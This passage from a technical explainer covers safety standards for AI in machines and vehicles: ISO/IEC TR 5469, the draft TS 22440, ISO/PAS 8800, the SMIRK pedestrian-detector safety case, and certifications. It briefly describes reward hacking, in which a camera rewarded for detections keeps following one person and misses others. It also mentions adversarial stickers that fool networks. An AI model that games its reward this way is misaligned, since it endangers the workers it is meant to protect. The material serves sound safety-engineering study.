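- *The operation must be representative.* A robot alone in an aisle at night adds hours to the total without ever testing whether it can detect people.
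- *Somebody must notice the failures.* If a worker jumps out of the way and tells nobody, the company will count a dangerous failure as a safe hour.
- *The software must not change.* The annex allows a company to combine hours from several sites only if they all used the identical version.

Retraining breaks the last condition. It can change millions of numbers throughout a network, which creates a new version whose count restarts at zero. Correcting a conventional program also creates a new version, but the engineer can at least show which parts the correction affects and concentrate the tests there. In a retrained network, nobody can identify a part that still behaves as it did before.

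This means a company has to choose between updating the network often and collecting more evidence about it. A fleet of 1,000 robots runs for 720,000 hours in a 30-day month. If the company retrains the network every month, it cannot show a rate below about four dangerous failures per million hours, however many years the fleet runs. Retraining the network for a new type of building can also break the second condition, because the earlier hours were recorded in other types of building.

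### Why learned software fits badly

The first difficulty is that nobody can fully specify what a person looks like. A laser scanner can follow a one-sentence rule, such as "stop if anything comes within 1.5 metres", and a tester can check it with a ruler. A rule for recognising people would have to cover someone crouching, someone in a wheelchair and someone whose upper body is hidden behind a large box. Developers instead train a neural network on thousands of labelled pictures. ISO/IEC TR 5469 says that the choice of training data replaces the formal specification. A tester can check whether the network gets particular pictures right, but not whether the pictures cover everything that matters.

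The second difficulty is that a network has no logic that people can review line by line. When a conventional program makes a bad decision, an engineer can trace it to the faulty instruction. A network's decision comes from a huge number of multiplications and additions, none of which means "this is a person". The paper on assuring AI-based systems makes the related point that engineers design how a network learns, not what it learns.

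This also weakens ordinary software tests. For conventional code, testers often measure coverage, the share of lines or branches their tests have run, since an untested branch may hide a fault. In a typical image network, nearly every calculation runs for every picture, so one photograph of an empty corridor could produce almost complete coverage without testing whether the network detects people.

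Engineers also cannot deal with one risk at a time in learned software. In a conventional safety system, they can match each risk to its own measure and test each measure separately. If they add pictures of crouching workers to a network's training data, they cannot be certain that it has learned to recognise crouching workers, and the new pictures might make it worse at recognising people who carry boxes. Engineers therefore have reason to repeat all the tests after every correction.

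A third difficulty is that failures cluster when conditions differ from the training data. ISO/IEC call it *data drift* when the inputs change, for example because of the seasons, new lighting or a replacement sensor. In *concept drift*, the right answer changes even though the input looks the same. If a company speeds up a machine, a distance at which people used to be safe may become dangerous, but a network trained at the old speed will still classify that distance as safe.

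Suppose a network has gone 3 million hours without a failure in brightly lit warehouses. A customer then dims the lights to save electricity, and the network begins to miss people in dark clothes. The earlier figure was correct for bright light, but it is very little evidence of how safe workers are in the dimmed warehouse. Adding a second camera with the same network would not help much, because both cameras would capture the same dark clothes in the same poor light.

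Most trained networks are deterministic, so the same picture produces the same answer every time. But engineers lack a way to predict the answer for a picture that nobody has tried. Two pictures that look identical to a person can also produce different answers, and ISO/IEC warn that ordinary sensor noise or a hardware fault may be enough to cause this.

### Should AI stay out of safety functions?

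*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* argues that railways do not currently use AI where they need high safety integrity levels (SILs) because AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, which implies failure rates far higher than a SIL allows.

Accuracy and failures per hour are different quantities, so comparing them takes care. Suppose a network misses one person in 100, and a robot meets two people an hour. The robot would miss someone every 50 hours on average, which is 20,000 times the limit of one per million hours. If the 99% accuracy refers to single pictures, the result could be far better, because the robot takes many pictures of each person. If the misses were independent, it would miss the same person five times in a row only once in 10 billion attempts. But they are not independent, because a network that misses a crouching worker in one picture will probably miss the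 same worker in the next. The true rate lies somewhere between the two figures, and the accuracy score is not enough to determine where.

Better networks would fail less often, but a company would still have to show that failures are rare enough. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution, recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. It also warns that adding AI makes a system more complex, which can reduce safety, especially when somebody later has to modify the system.

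The main reply is that some safety functions cannot be built without AI. A laser scanner can stop a slow robot for any obstacle, because an unnecessary stop delays it by only a few seconds. A car at motorway speed cannot brake hard for every plastic bag, since the car behind might hit it, so it has to distinguish a bag from a child. Nobody has written conventional rules that do this reliably. Without AI, the whole task would fall to a human driver, who also makes mistakes. Part of this argument appears even in cautious documents. ISO/IEC values AI in safety functions for its potential to provide new ways of reducing risk.

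Supporters of AI can also point to history. Before the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, Lundteigen recalls, many professionals doubted that anyone could use them for safety. They argued that software was less transparent than wiring, that its faults could stay hidden until particular conditions triggered them, and that it was too easy to change. Since the 1990s, industry has developed ways to deal with these objections, and software has made possible things that relays could not do, such as systems that report their own faults.

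Almost the same objections now apply to neural networks, so they may not be permanent. But engineers made conventional software acceptable largely by specifying it precisely and reviewing it closely, and they can do neither with a neural network. They will need another kind of evidence, which ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 are attempts to describe.

The better test for any particular product is whether conventional equipment can detect when the product needs to enter a simple safe state and bring it there. This is possible for the warehouse robot, so the laser scanner remains the better choice for its stopping function. A driverless car has no such easy option, so its maker has a real case for using AI and a much heavier burden of proof. A company that wants AI in a safety function mainly because a camera is cheaper than a scanner has a weak case, since it would be swapping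 a part with a known failure rate for one whose failure rate may take years to establish.

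## Using AI in a safety function: ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/IEC TS 22440

Engineers cannot fully specify a neural network or review its logic line by line, so a developer who wants to put one in a safety function needs other evidence that it is safe. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, gives developers a way to classify what they are building and a long list of methods for gathering that evidence. The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this advice into requirements.

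### Three uses of AI

TR 5469 covers three uses:

1. *AI inside a safety function*, such as a neural network that decides when a robot has to stop.
2. *A conventional safety function that guards a machine controlled by AI*, such as a laser scanner that can stop the robot regardless of its navigation software.
3. *AI as a tool for designing a safety function*, such as a coding assistant that writes the program for the robot's brakes.

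ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers methods only for guards and protective devices, the second of the three steps in reducing risk. It does not explain how a company that uses AI to design a lighter, inherently safer robot arm should check the result.

### Usage levels

The first half of the classification describes where the AI is and how directly it affects safety. ISO/IEC define six usage levels, and the last column shows how each one applies to a warehouse robot.

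| Level | Where the AI is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A network stops the robot when it detects a person |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, but unable to make decisions automatically | A network warns technicians that the brakes are wearing out |
| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A coding assistant writes the program that decides when to stop |
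| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot | A coding assistant writes the program that displays brake wear |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A network plans routes, which affects how often the scanner has to stop the robot |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network counts the boxes on the shelves |

The letters do not strictly rank uses by danger. A coding assistant at level B1 could put the same mistake into every robot the company sells. The risk at level A2 depends on how much people rely on the AI. If technicians replace the brakes only when the network warns them, its failure to warn them could be as dangerous as a failure to detect a person.

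Level D also requires engineers to separate the AI from the safety function, not just leave it out. For example, they can run the AI in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer whose programs cannot affect the rest.

### Technology classes

The second half of the classification is about whether existing functional safety methods are enough for the technology:

- *Class I*: Engineers can develop and review it using existing standards. A simple formula for braking distance, with numbers that an engineer chose by hand, would normally belong here.
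- *Class II*: Existing standards cover only part of the work, but developers can identify extra methods that cover the rest.
- *Class III*: Existing standards do not work, and nobody knows of other methods that would reduce the risk enough.

One product can contain technology from several classes. Existing standards work for the code libraries that a neural network runs on, so the libraries can be Class I even if the trained network is Class II or III. A robot maker can therefore leave much of the system to its ordinary safety engineers.

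Developers can sometimes replace a network with Class I technology. If they study a network and find that it slows the robot on wet floors because heavy loads make the robot skid, they can write that rule as conventional software instead.

The boundary between Classes II and III is less clear because it depends on whether developers can find enough extra methods, and ISO/IEC give no error rate or number of tests for deciding this. Two competent assessors could therefore put the same network in different classes.

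### What each combination leads to

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing functional safety standards | Apply existing standards as far as possible and add requirements for the rest | No known methods reduce the risk enough |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only during development. At level D, it can keep learning while in use because its mistakes cannot affect the safety function.

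TR 5469 gives two examples, a pedestrian detector in a car and a warehouse robot, and puts the neural networks of both in Class II. For these networks, its table calls for an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to put together from existing standards and the methods in the rest of the document. With Class III technology, the developer's practical options are to redesign the product so that the AI is at level D, or to do without AI.

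The classification does not account for how badly someone could be hurt. A company still has to determine the safety integrity level (SIL) first, and using AI does not lower it.

Even for a Class II network, IEC 61508 recommends against using AI from SIL 2 upwards. According to *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022), the reasons are that AI may make it harder to show that software meets its specification, has no built-in design faults, behaves predictably and is simple enough to understand and test. A company with a Class II network at SIL 2 would therefore have to answer each of these objections. The same paper describes the standards for railway software, the process industry and machinery as equally strict.

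### From desirable properties to evidence

For a Class II component, ISO/IEC divide the work into three stages: collecting data, learning from it and producing outputs. At each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, such as robustness, and breaks them into specific topics. The developer then selects methods for each topic and decides what results would be acceptable. Finally, the developer has to argue that these results together reduce the risk to a tolerable level.

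ISO/IEC's example robot has cameras and a neural network that estimates the distance to everything in the picture. Conventional software stops the robot if anything is too close. This is a clever design because the network does not have to recognise people. Engineers can check its estimates against measured distances, whereas they would struggle to define everything that counts as a person. The table below uses ISO/IEC's properties for this robot, but its examples of evidence are for a network that does have to detect people.

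| Property | What the developer needs to know | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Which people and conditions the network must handle | A list of required situations; written rules for labelling pictures |
| Domain shift | Whether it works in warehouses unlike those in the training data | Trials at new sites |
| Verifiability | How to measure errors, and when testing is complete | A test plan with stopping criteria set in advance |
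| Robustness | Whether dust, noise or an ageing camera changes the answer | Tests with altered pictures |
| Interpretability | Whether people can understand the results | Reviews of what the network detected and where |
| Transparency | Why engineers chose this type of model | Design records |

Human supervision can make a system more dangerous, and is one of several risk factors that are easy to overlook. ISO/IEC give the example of a driver who does not know there is black ice on the road, cannot understand why the car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

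Another risk is reward hacking, which Japan's 2017 draft also warned about. A moving camera that earns a reward for detecting people might keep following the same person and miss someone in another part of the building. A developer can reduce this risk by having an independent system check the claimed detections.

People can also fool a network on purpose, for example with specially designed stickers. ISO/IEC accept that a developer may sometimes leave out protection against such attacks if only the attackers could be harmed. This will rarely be true in a warehouse, where a sticker one worker puts on a shelf could endanger a colleague.

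Faulty hardware may be less of a worry. ISO/IEC cite research that found deep neural networks were not very vulnerable to soft errors, the brief faults that can change a number in a computer's memory. Developers can test this by changing some of the network's numbers and seeing whether it still detects people.

### Checking the data and the model

ISO/IEC suggest four checks on the test data, all based on the hazard analysis:

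1. Every dangerous situation in the analysis has matching data.
2. The data cover all reasonable variations of each situation.
3. There are enough data for each situation, and they are varied enough.
4. The network's answers do not change when a picture changes in ways that should not matter.

The second check quickly becomes difficult. Suppose a company describes each scene by five features (posture, clothing, lighting, distance and how much of the person is hidden), each with four possible values. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. For a medium level of strictness, ISO/IEC mention *pair-wise coverage*, in which every pair of values from different features appears together at least once. Sixteen carefully chosen scenes can achieve this.

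But those 16 scenes include only a quarter of the 64 possible combinations of any three features, so they could easily leave out a crouching worker in dark clothes under dim light. If the risk is severe, the company can cover every combination of three features, which takes at least 64 scenes. It also needs many pictures of each scene, because two crouching workers in dark clothes can still look quite different.

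A high accuracy score can hide a serious fault. If one picture in 1,000 shows somebody in a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user could still be 99.9% accurate. ISO and IEC therefore recommend using several measures and including rare but serious events in the test data more often than they happen in real life.

Simulation lets a company test situations that would be too dangerous to stage, such as someone falling in front of a moving robot. The company first has to show that the simulator is realistic enough, partly by comparing its results with physical tests. Otherwise, a network could pass thousands of simulated tests with perfect lighting and then fail in a dusty warehouse.

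Engineers can also use heat maps, which show what influenced a particular decision. A heat map might reveal that a network recognises workers by their yellow jackets and would miss a visitor in a grey coat. Heat maps help engineers find such faults, but they cannot prove that a network is safe. ISO/IEC warn that explaining only some of a network's layers is not enough, because processes in the other layers may not fit the explanation.

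### Building safety around the network

ISO/IEC prefer an architecture that tolerates the network's failures over one that relies only on improving the network. They describe three arrangements, which a developer can combine.

In a *back-up* design, a conventional function takes over when something detects that the network may be unsafe. For a warehouse robot, the back-up can cut the power and apply the brakes. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its back-up has to keep it flying. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023), which collects designs of this kind, concludes that adopting the newer designs in aviation is "far from straightforward".

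*Supervision.* The network makes the decisions, but a simpler function keeps them within safe limits. The right limit depends on the situation. Ignoring reaction time, a robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared can safely travel at 2 metres per second with one metre of clear space ahead, but only at 1 metre per second with 25 centimetres. A fixed limit low enough for the second case would slow the robot everywhere and lose the company much of the benefit of using AI. A limit that changes with the clear space needs a trustworthy measurement of distance, so the company may have to fit a laser scanner anyway.

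With *redundancy*, several networks do the same job, and the system compares or combines their answers. If two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, they will both miss one person in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, they will both miss about one person in 10,000, 100 times as many. ISO/IEC therefore suggest making the networks as different as possible, with separate teams, training data, labelling rules and types of sensor.

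The final text of TR 5469 presents the three arrangements as alternatives. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, treated redundancy more as a last resort, for cases with no known back-up or safe limits. That approach is better for most products because it is very hard to prove that two networks do not share a weakness.

A back-up also needs a monitor that detects when to switch to it. ISO/IEC describe monitors that check the inputs, the outputs or the network's internal activity. An input monitor looks for pictures unlike the training data, such as the first pictures from a warehouse with coloured lights. Simple limits on brightness or contrast are unlikely to be enough, because each can be normal while the combination is unfamiliar. The network's confidence score is also unreliable, since it is often high when the network is wrong.

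A monitor also has to avoid too many false alarms. A robot that takes 10 pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the monitor wrongly rejects one picture in 1,000 and the robot stops each time, it will make 36 unnecessary stops an hour. The company could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then accept more pictures that the network cannot handle. If people's safety depends on the monitor, the company also needs evidence that the monitor works.

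### Two designs for the warehouse robot

In the first design, a learned person detector is the only thing that stops the robot. The detector is at level A1 and in Class II at best. ISO/IEC classify the network in their own example the same way, but their acceptance criteria are mostly documents and analyses, such as test plans and independently reviewed results. The criteria do not include a maximum error rate, so the company has to set one.

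*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes giving the AI a share of the dangerous failures allowed for the whole system. Suppose the stopping function has the limit from the earlier SIL 2 example, 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour, and the company gives half of this to the detector. If five people an hour step in front of the robot, the detector may miss at most one in 50 million. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 150 million realistic, independent test encounters without a miss.

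The same paper warns against simply counting errors, because some matter more than others. Mistaking a pallet for a person causes a short delay, but the reverse error could cause a serious injury.

In the second design, a conventional laser scanner stops the robot and the detector only helps plan routes. The detector seems to belong at level C, because bad routes take the robot close to people more often, which makes the scanner act more often. The company could argue for level D if it designs the scanner and brakes to cope with people constantly stepping in front of the robot, so that even the worst routes would not overload them.

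The company would also have to keep the detector from interfering in other ways. Suppose the scanner reacts to anything within 1.5 metres. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs one metre to stop. If a fault in the route planner could raise its speed to 3 metres per second, it would need 2.25 metres and would hit someone even though the scanner worked. The company therefore has to enforce the speed limit with conventional equipment that the planner cannot change.

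| | Detector stops the robot | Scanner stops the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Usage level of the detector | A1 | C, or D with enough separation |
| Requirements for the stopping function | Existing standards, plus extra ones that the company has to write | Existing standards |
| Main evidence | Coverage of the data, a very low rate of missed people, and a monitor that works | Failure rates of the scanner, controller and brakes; proof that the detector cannot affect them |
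| After retraining the detector | Test the stopping function again | Check that the separation still holds and that the routes are sensible |
| Main drawback | Very hard to prove safe | Stops for harmless objects too |

Most developers would choose the second design because assessors already know how to judge the evidence for it. It also lets developers release a better detector after fairly simple checks, without repeating the safety tests.

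### A hydrogen leak forecaster

The choice between levels C and D also matters in a recent study of ship refuelling. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents an AI system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread. A conventional emergency shutdown stops the refuelling automatically when hydrogen makes up about 4% of the air, the level at which it becomes flammable. The forecasts are meant to help operators act earlier and avoid a costly shutdown.

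A group of small neural networks first estimates the size of the leak, using readings from 29 sensors during the first 10 seconds. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts how much hydrogen there will be at each point and how uncertain the prediction is. The proposed design also includes a check on the incoming data, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs and human operators who can override the AI.

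Flehmig and colleagues developed and tested the models with data from 22 experiments and 10 simulations of leaks in a channel 5.8 metres long, not on a ship. The average error in the estimated leak size was 0.052 grams per second. This is small compared with the largest leak, 1.27 grams per second, but larger than the smallest, about 0.04.

The forecasts of hydrogen concentration were off by about 1.8 percentage points on average, which is good for a forecast given that the sensors are accurate only to within one point. But the error is large compared with the 4% limit, because gas forecast to reach 3% could easily turn out to be flammable. The system could be useful as an early warning, but it would be a poor replacement for the emergency shutdown.

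Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at level D because the shutdown works independently of it. This is debatable, since the forecasts are meant to make shutdowns rarer, and one ISO/IEC example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. However, ISO/IEC say that a system that helps a human supervisor can be at either level. At level C, the developers would need extra requirements for any Class II model and could not let it learn while in use.

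The operators' behaviour could determine whether level D is justified. A wrong forecast does little harm if they only ever use forecasts as a reason to act sooner. But if they start to ignore rising sensor readings because the forecast looks reassuring, the AI is affecting safety, and level D is hard to defend.

### What is known about ISO/IEC TS 22440

Flehmig and colleagues also note that TR 5469 leaves gaps without recommendations. TS 22440 should fill some of them. Its three parts contain requirements (Part 1), guidance (Part 2) and examples (Part 3).

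SC 42 originally planned a single document, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists that project as abandoned in May 2024 (code 20.98). SC 42 seems to have reorganised the work rather than changed its mind, because the proposal for Part 3 on BSI's website gives the same scope as before. The same joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the whole series.

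In June 2026, ISO listed all three parts of TS 22440 at 30.60, the code for a committee draft whose comment period has closed. The committee can now revise the text and either ask for more comments or move to a vote on the final draft. ISO gives no publication date, but 2027 looks more likely than 2026. Egawa and Mariani expected TR 5469 in summer 2023, when it was already at the final draft stage, but it came out about six months later.

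The committee also has to meet ISO's new 36-month limit. DIN began its matching German project for Part 1 in February 2025. If the international project started at about the same time, the 36 months would end in early 2028.

Part 1 will set requirements for the properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures that TR 5469 describes. It covers the same three uses of AI, but the third now includes using AI to verify safety functions as well as to design them. A company that uses a language model to write tests for its braking software would therefore be in scope. Parts 2 and 3 will also cover how security threats can affect safety.

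It is not clear from the published summaries whether Part 1 keeps the usage levels and technology classes, or whether it limits AI to certain SILs. These points matter most to a robot maker. If Part 1 set a maximum error rate or a minimum amount of testing for Class II technology, companies would no longer have to invent their own. If it only required companies to choose suitable methods and document the choice, assessors would still disagree about what is enough.

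The methods may not be ready. In a conference abstract, exida, a company that certifies functional safety products, says the work is taking longer than expected and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task or whether "crucial methods are still to be discovered". The proposal on BSI's website is much more optimistic and promises best practices for "robust and resilient safety functions". The abstract is probably more accurate for level A1, where developers still have no practical way to prove very low failure rates. For level C and D designs, existing methods already cover much of what is needed, since most of the evidence is about conventional equipment.

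A company that needs AI at level A1 now can use TR 5469 to write its own requirements, but it should agree them with its assessor before collecting any training data. It should also keep the data, test results and reasons for each choice in a form that it can later compare with Part 1. If the final text requires a kind of test the company never ran, the company may still be able to use its old pictures, but probably only if it recorded where and how they were taken.

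## Standards for vehicles, robots and machines that contain AI

Developers who follow ISO/IEC TR 5469 still have to write many of a neural network's safety requirements on their own. Standards for a single industry reduce this work, because a committee that writes only about cars can assume a road, brakes and usually a driver. The car industry has made the most progress and has published a document on AI components. Robot makers have detailed new safety standards, but these contain little about learned behaviour.

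### Three standards for cars

| Standard | Question for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if the electronics or software have a fault? | A broken connection stops the camera from sending pictures |
| ISO 21448 | What if everything works as designed, but the design isn't good enough? | Glare from a low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | How can both problems arise in an AI component, and what limits them? | The training pictures contained hardly any low sun |

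ISO 26262 is the car industry's version of IEC 61508. The developer rates each hazard for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and for how easily the driver can control it. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D is the strictest. A life-threatening hazard in a very common situation is ASIL B if drivers can easily control it and ASIL D if they can hardly control it. Hazards with low ratings get no ASIL, and engineers mark them "QM", for quality management, which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

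ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on pedestrian crossings, cites the standard's example of a detector that ignores a skateboarder moving faster than any pedestrian in its training data. No part has failed, so a search for faults would find nothing. The developer has to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the known ones, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks.

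A hazard can look unimportant under ISO 26262 and still need work under ISO 21448. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on motorways. The software could mistake an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and offer to steer. If the driver accepts, the car leaves its lane. Under ISO 26262 this hazard is rated only QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448 the developer has to assess the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and the driver might not always prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, warn that companies often treat a QM rating as a reason to stop examining a hazard.

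### ISO/PAS 8800 step by step

ISO/PAS 8800 covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. It does not cover hazard analysis, so a developer needs to complete that for the whole vehicle before applying the standard.

In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), the committee explains why it set no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk: the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. Each project has to build its own case instead. The work has five main parts:

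1. *AI safety requirements.* The developer takes the safety requirements that the vehicle's engineers have given to the AI system and turns them into properties that somebody can test. This includes defining the *input space*, the range of conditions the AI has to handle.
2. *The data life cycle.* Engineers specify, design, collect, check and maintain each dataset much as they would a physical part. They also analyse how gaps in it could cause harm. Every safety requirement needs a link to the data that supports it, and every data requirement needs a link back.
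3. *Analysis of insufficient performance.* When the AI makes an error, the developer works out whether it could cause harm and what caused it. The cause may be a vague requirement, missing data or the design of the model, and each needs a different correction.
4. *The assurance argument.* This is a structured case that the AI is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. The developer should start it early, because it shows which evidence is still missing.
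5. *Monitoring after release.* The company collects data from cars on the road, checks whether the argument still holds and responds to new risks. If it retrains the model, it has to test and approve the new version before sending it to customers.

The developer does a good deal of testing between the third and fourth parts, in two stages. The developer first checks that the AI system meets its own requirements, then tests the complete vehicle to check that meeting those requirements achieves what the vehicle needs.

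In a component that contains AI, ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to the AI part. If conventional software sharpens an image before a neural network analyses it, that software stays under ISO 26262. This can save a lot of work, since a car company already has people and tools for conventional software.

### One requirement from start to finish

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents an unusually complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, a system that brakes a simulated car in an emergency. The safety case predates ISO/PAS 8800 and follows a method from the University of York, but the steps are similar enough to show how to build a safety case under the standard.

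The vehicle-level goal is for the car to brake automatically if, and only if, it is about to hit a pedestrian. The "only if" matters because needless sudden braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to prevent it.

When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, the AI detector must recognise whether it is a pedestrian. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a vehicle travels about 78 metres in four seconds.

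One measurable target is that the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The limit can be this high because it applies to single pictures, and the camera takes ten a second. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 27 metres to stop from 70 km/h. The detector therefore has about 26 pictures in which to find the pedestrian while the car can still stop in time. A few scattered misses do little harm, but a long run of them could be fatal, so Borg and colleagues also require that, in 99% of sequences of five pictures, the detector miss a pedestrian no more than once.

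The data had to include pictures of people at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and from every angle, standing or moving at up to 15 km/h, and sometimes only partly visible. The simulator produced 4,928 scenes with eight kinds of pedestrian.

In independent tests on new pictures, the network missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, but it mistook too many other objects for people, which is a separate hazard. A "safety cage", a second network that rejects pictures unlike the training data, cut these false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23. It also rejected many real pedestrians, so the share missed rose about 18-fold to 3.2%, still within the 7% target.

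The verdict that SMIRK met all its requirements depends on which of two limits is applied to the sequences of five pictures. The written requirement allows 1% of these sequences to contain two or more misses, but the results are compared with a limit of 3%. The complete system scored 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. The discrepancy may just be a slip in the write-up, but an assessor would have to ask which limit the braking function needs.

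The average also hides a serious weakness in detecting partly visible pedestrians. In the team's earlier internal tests, only 778 of 139,526 pictures showed one. The complete system missed 185 of those, or 24%, and they made up 87% of all its misses. This is one of the most important cases on a real street, because a child stepping out from behind a parked car is partly visible at first. A separate target for partly visible people would have revealed the problem.

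SMIRK's conditions were also very easy, with a country road, clear daylight, no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian. Borg and colleagues chose these conditions so that they could finish a whole safety case, which was still large. All the tests took place in a simulator. In November 2026, ISO published a standard that gives developers and regulators a common way to show that virtual tests of automated driving are trustworthy, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*.

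### Where the targets come from

SMIRK's team adapted the 7% from earlier research and checked that it worked in their simulator, but did not calculate it from an acceptable number of deaths. This is a common weakness. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) finds that researchers agree on the need to connect a model's performance to the safety of the whole system, but have done little to explain how.

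ISO/PAS 8800 does not fill this gap. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes somebody has already divided the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for each AI component. Nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves part of the time and ask a human to take over when necessary.

The example figures from Abbaspour and colleagues show how difficult this is. They require the motorway detector to be right at least 99% of the time and wrong no more than once in ten hours. A detector that makes five decisions a second makes 180,000 in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors. The second limit is therefore 1,800 times stricter than the first, unless errors are counted differently in the two limits. They also suggest a limit of one undesired event per million kilometres for the whole function. At 100 km/h, one error in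 ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so at most one error in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. The developer would need evidence for that too, for example from tests of how quickly drivers notice the mistake. Abbaspour and colleagues present their figures only as a proof of concept, and they recommend comparing test results with the vehicle's target and tightening the requirements until they fit.

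A new project could eventually provide better numbers. In September 2026, Chinese state media reported that experts from China and the United States would jointly lead an international standard on AI safety in cars, with measurable indicators. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, quotes Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, who gives a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours of driving, to be divided among the AI subsystems. That is ten times the highest failure rate allowed under SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508. The comparison is fair only if "failure" means a dangerous failure, and the report does not define the term.

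ISO's catalogue has also listed ISO/PAS 8800 itself as "to be revised" since 10 February 2026, just over a year after its publication, but the current edition remains valid for now. For fully automated driving systems, developers can also use ISO/TS 5083, which was published in 2025 (*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, 2025) and has an annex that applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

One subject for the revision is language models that help control a car. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines a model whose slow answer delays the steering. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in one second, so a correct answer can arrive too late to be useful. The paper concludes that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for such models. It also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment (making a system act in line with human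 values).

### What certifiers have checked

Several companies now advertise certificates for AI in cars, nearly all of which cover the company's processes. In August 2025, the testing firm SGS-TÜV Saar awarded the Chinese carmaker Geely what it called the world's first certification under ISO/PAS 8800. According to SGS's *Geely Auto Awarded First Global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI Safety Certification* (2025), the assessors confirmed that Geely's "safety process architecture" meets the standard. A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its own first certificate, which covers management processes at the research and development centre of Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker.

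In a third case, which is closer to a product, TÜV SÜD certified the way the Israeli company Mobileye develops automatic emergency braking in October 2026. Gasgoo's *Mobileye Receives TÜV SÜD's First AEB Development and Testing Certificate* (2026) reports that the auditors checked the development process against ISO 21448, so the certificate is not under ISO/PAS 8800.

None of these certificates covers how often a particular neural network misses a pedestrian. A carmaker that buys a detector from a certified supplier still needs the assurance argument for that detector, including the conditions under which the supplier tested it.

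Assessors also have some freedom in what they accept. TÜV Rheinland, which sells audits against ISO/PAS 8800, warns on its page about the standard that the requirements "are not always clearly defined". Certificates from different firms may therefore represent different amounts of work, so a buyer should ask for the assessment report as well.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025), from the Swedish research institute RISE, describes in more detail how to assess a single component, in this case a neural network that estimates how full a car's battery is. If the estimate is too low, the car may keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

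The design puts a simple conventional monitor next to the network. The monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block an estimate that would lead to overheating. An assessor can judge the monitor under ISO 26262 in the usual way. The network still needs extra work under ISO/PAS 8800, but less than it would without the monitor, which protects against overheating, the worst outcome.

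The monitor cannot catch every fault, though. If the network's estimate sticks at 60%, a simple range check would accept it because the value is plausible. Skoglund and colleagues therefore list the faults that the network itself must handle and test it with disturbed sensor readings. They left out ISO 21448, which they considered unnecessary for a system without complex sensors such as cameras. The study demonstrates an assessment method and does not certify a battery on sale.

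### Robot arms and other machines

In 2025, ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* treats the robot as an incomplete machine, since an arm on its own has no task. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* covers the finished installation, from design to disposal. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the main change is that manufacturers no longer have to infer many of the functional safety requirements.

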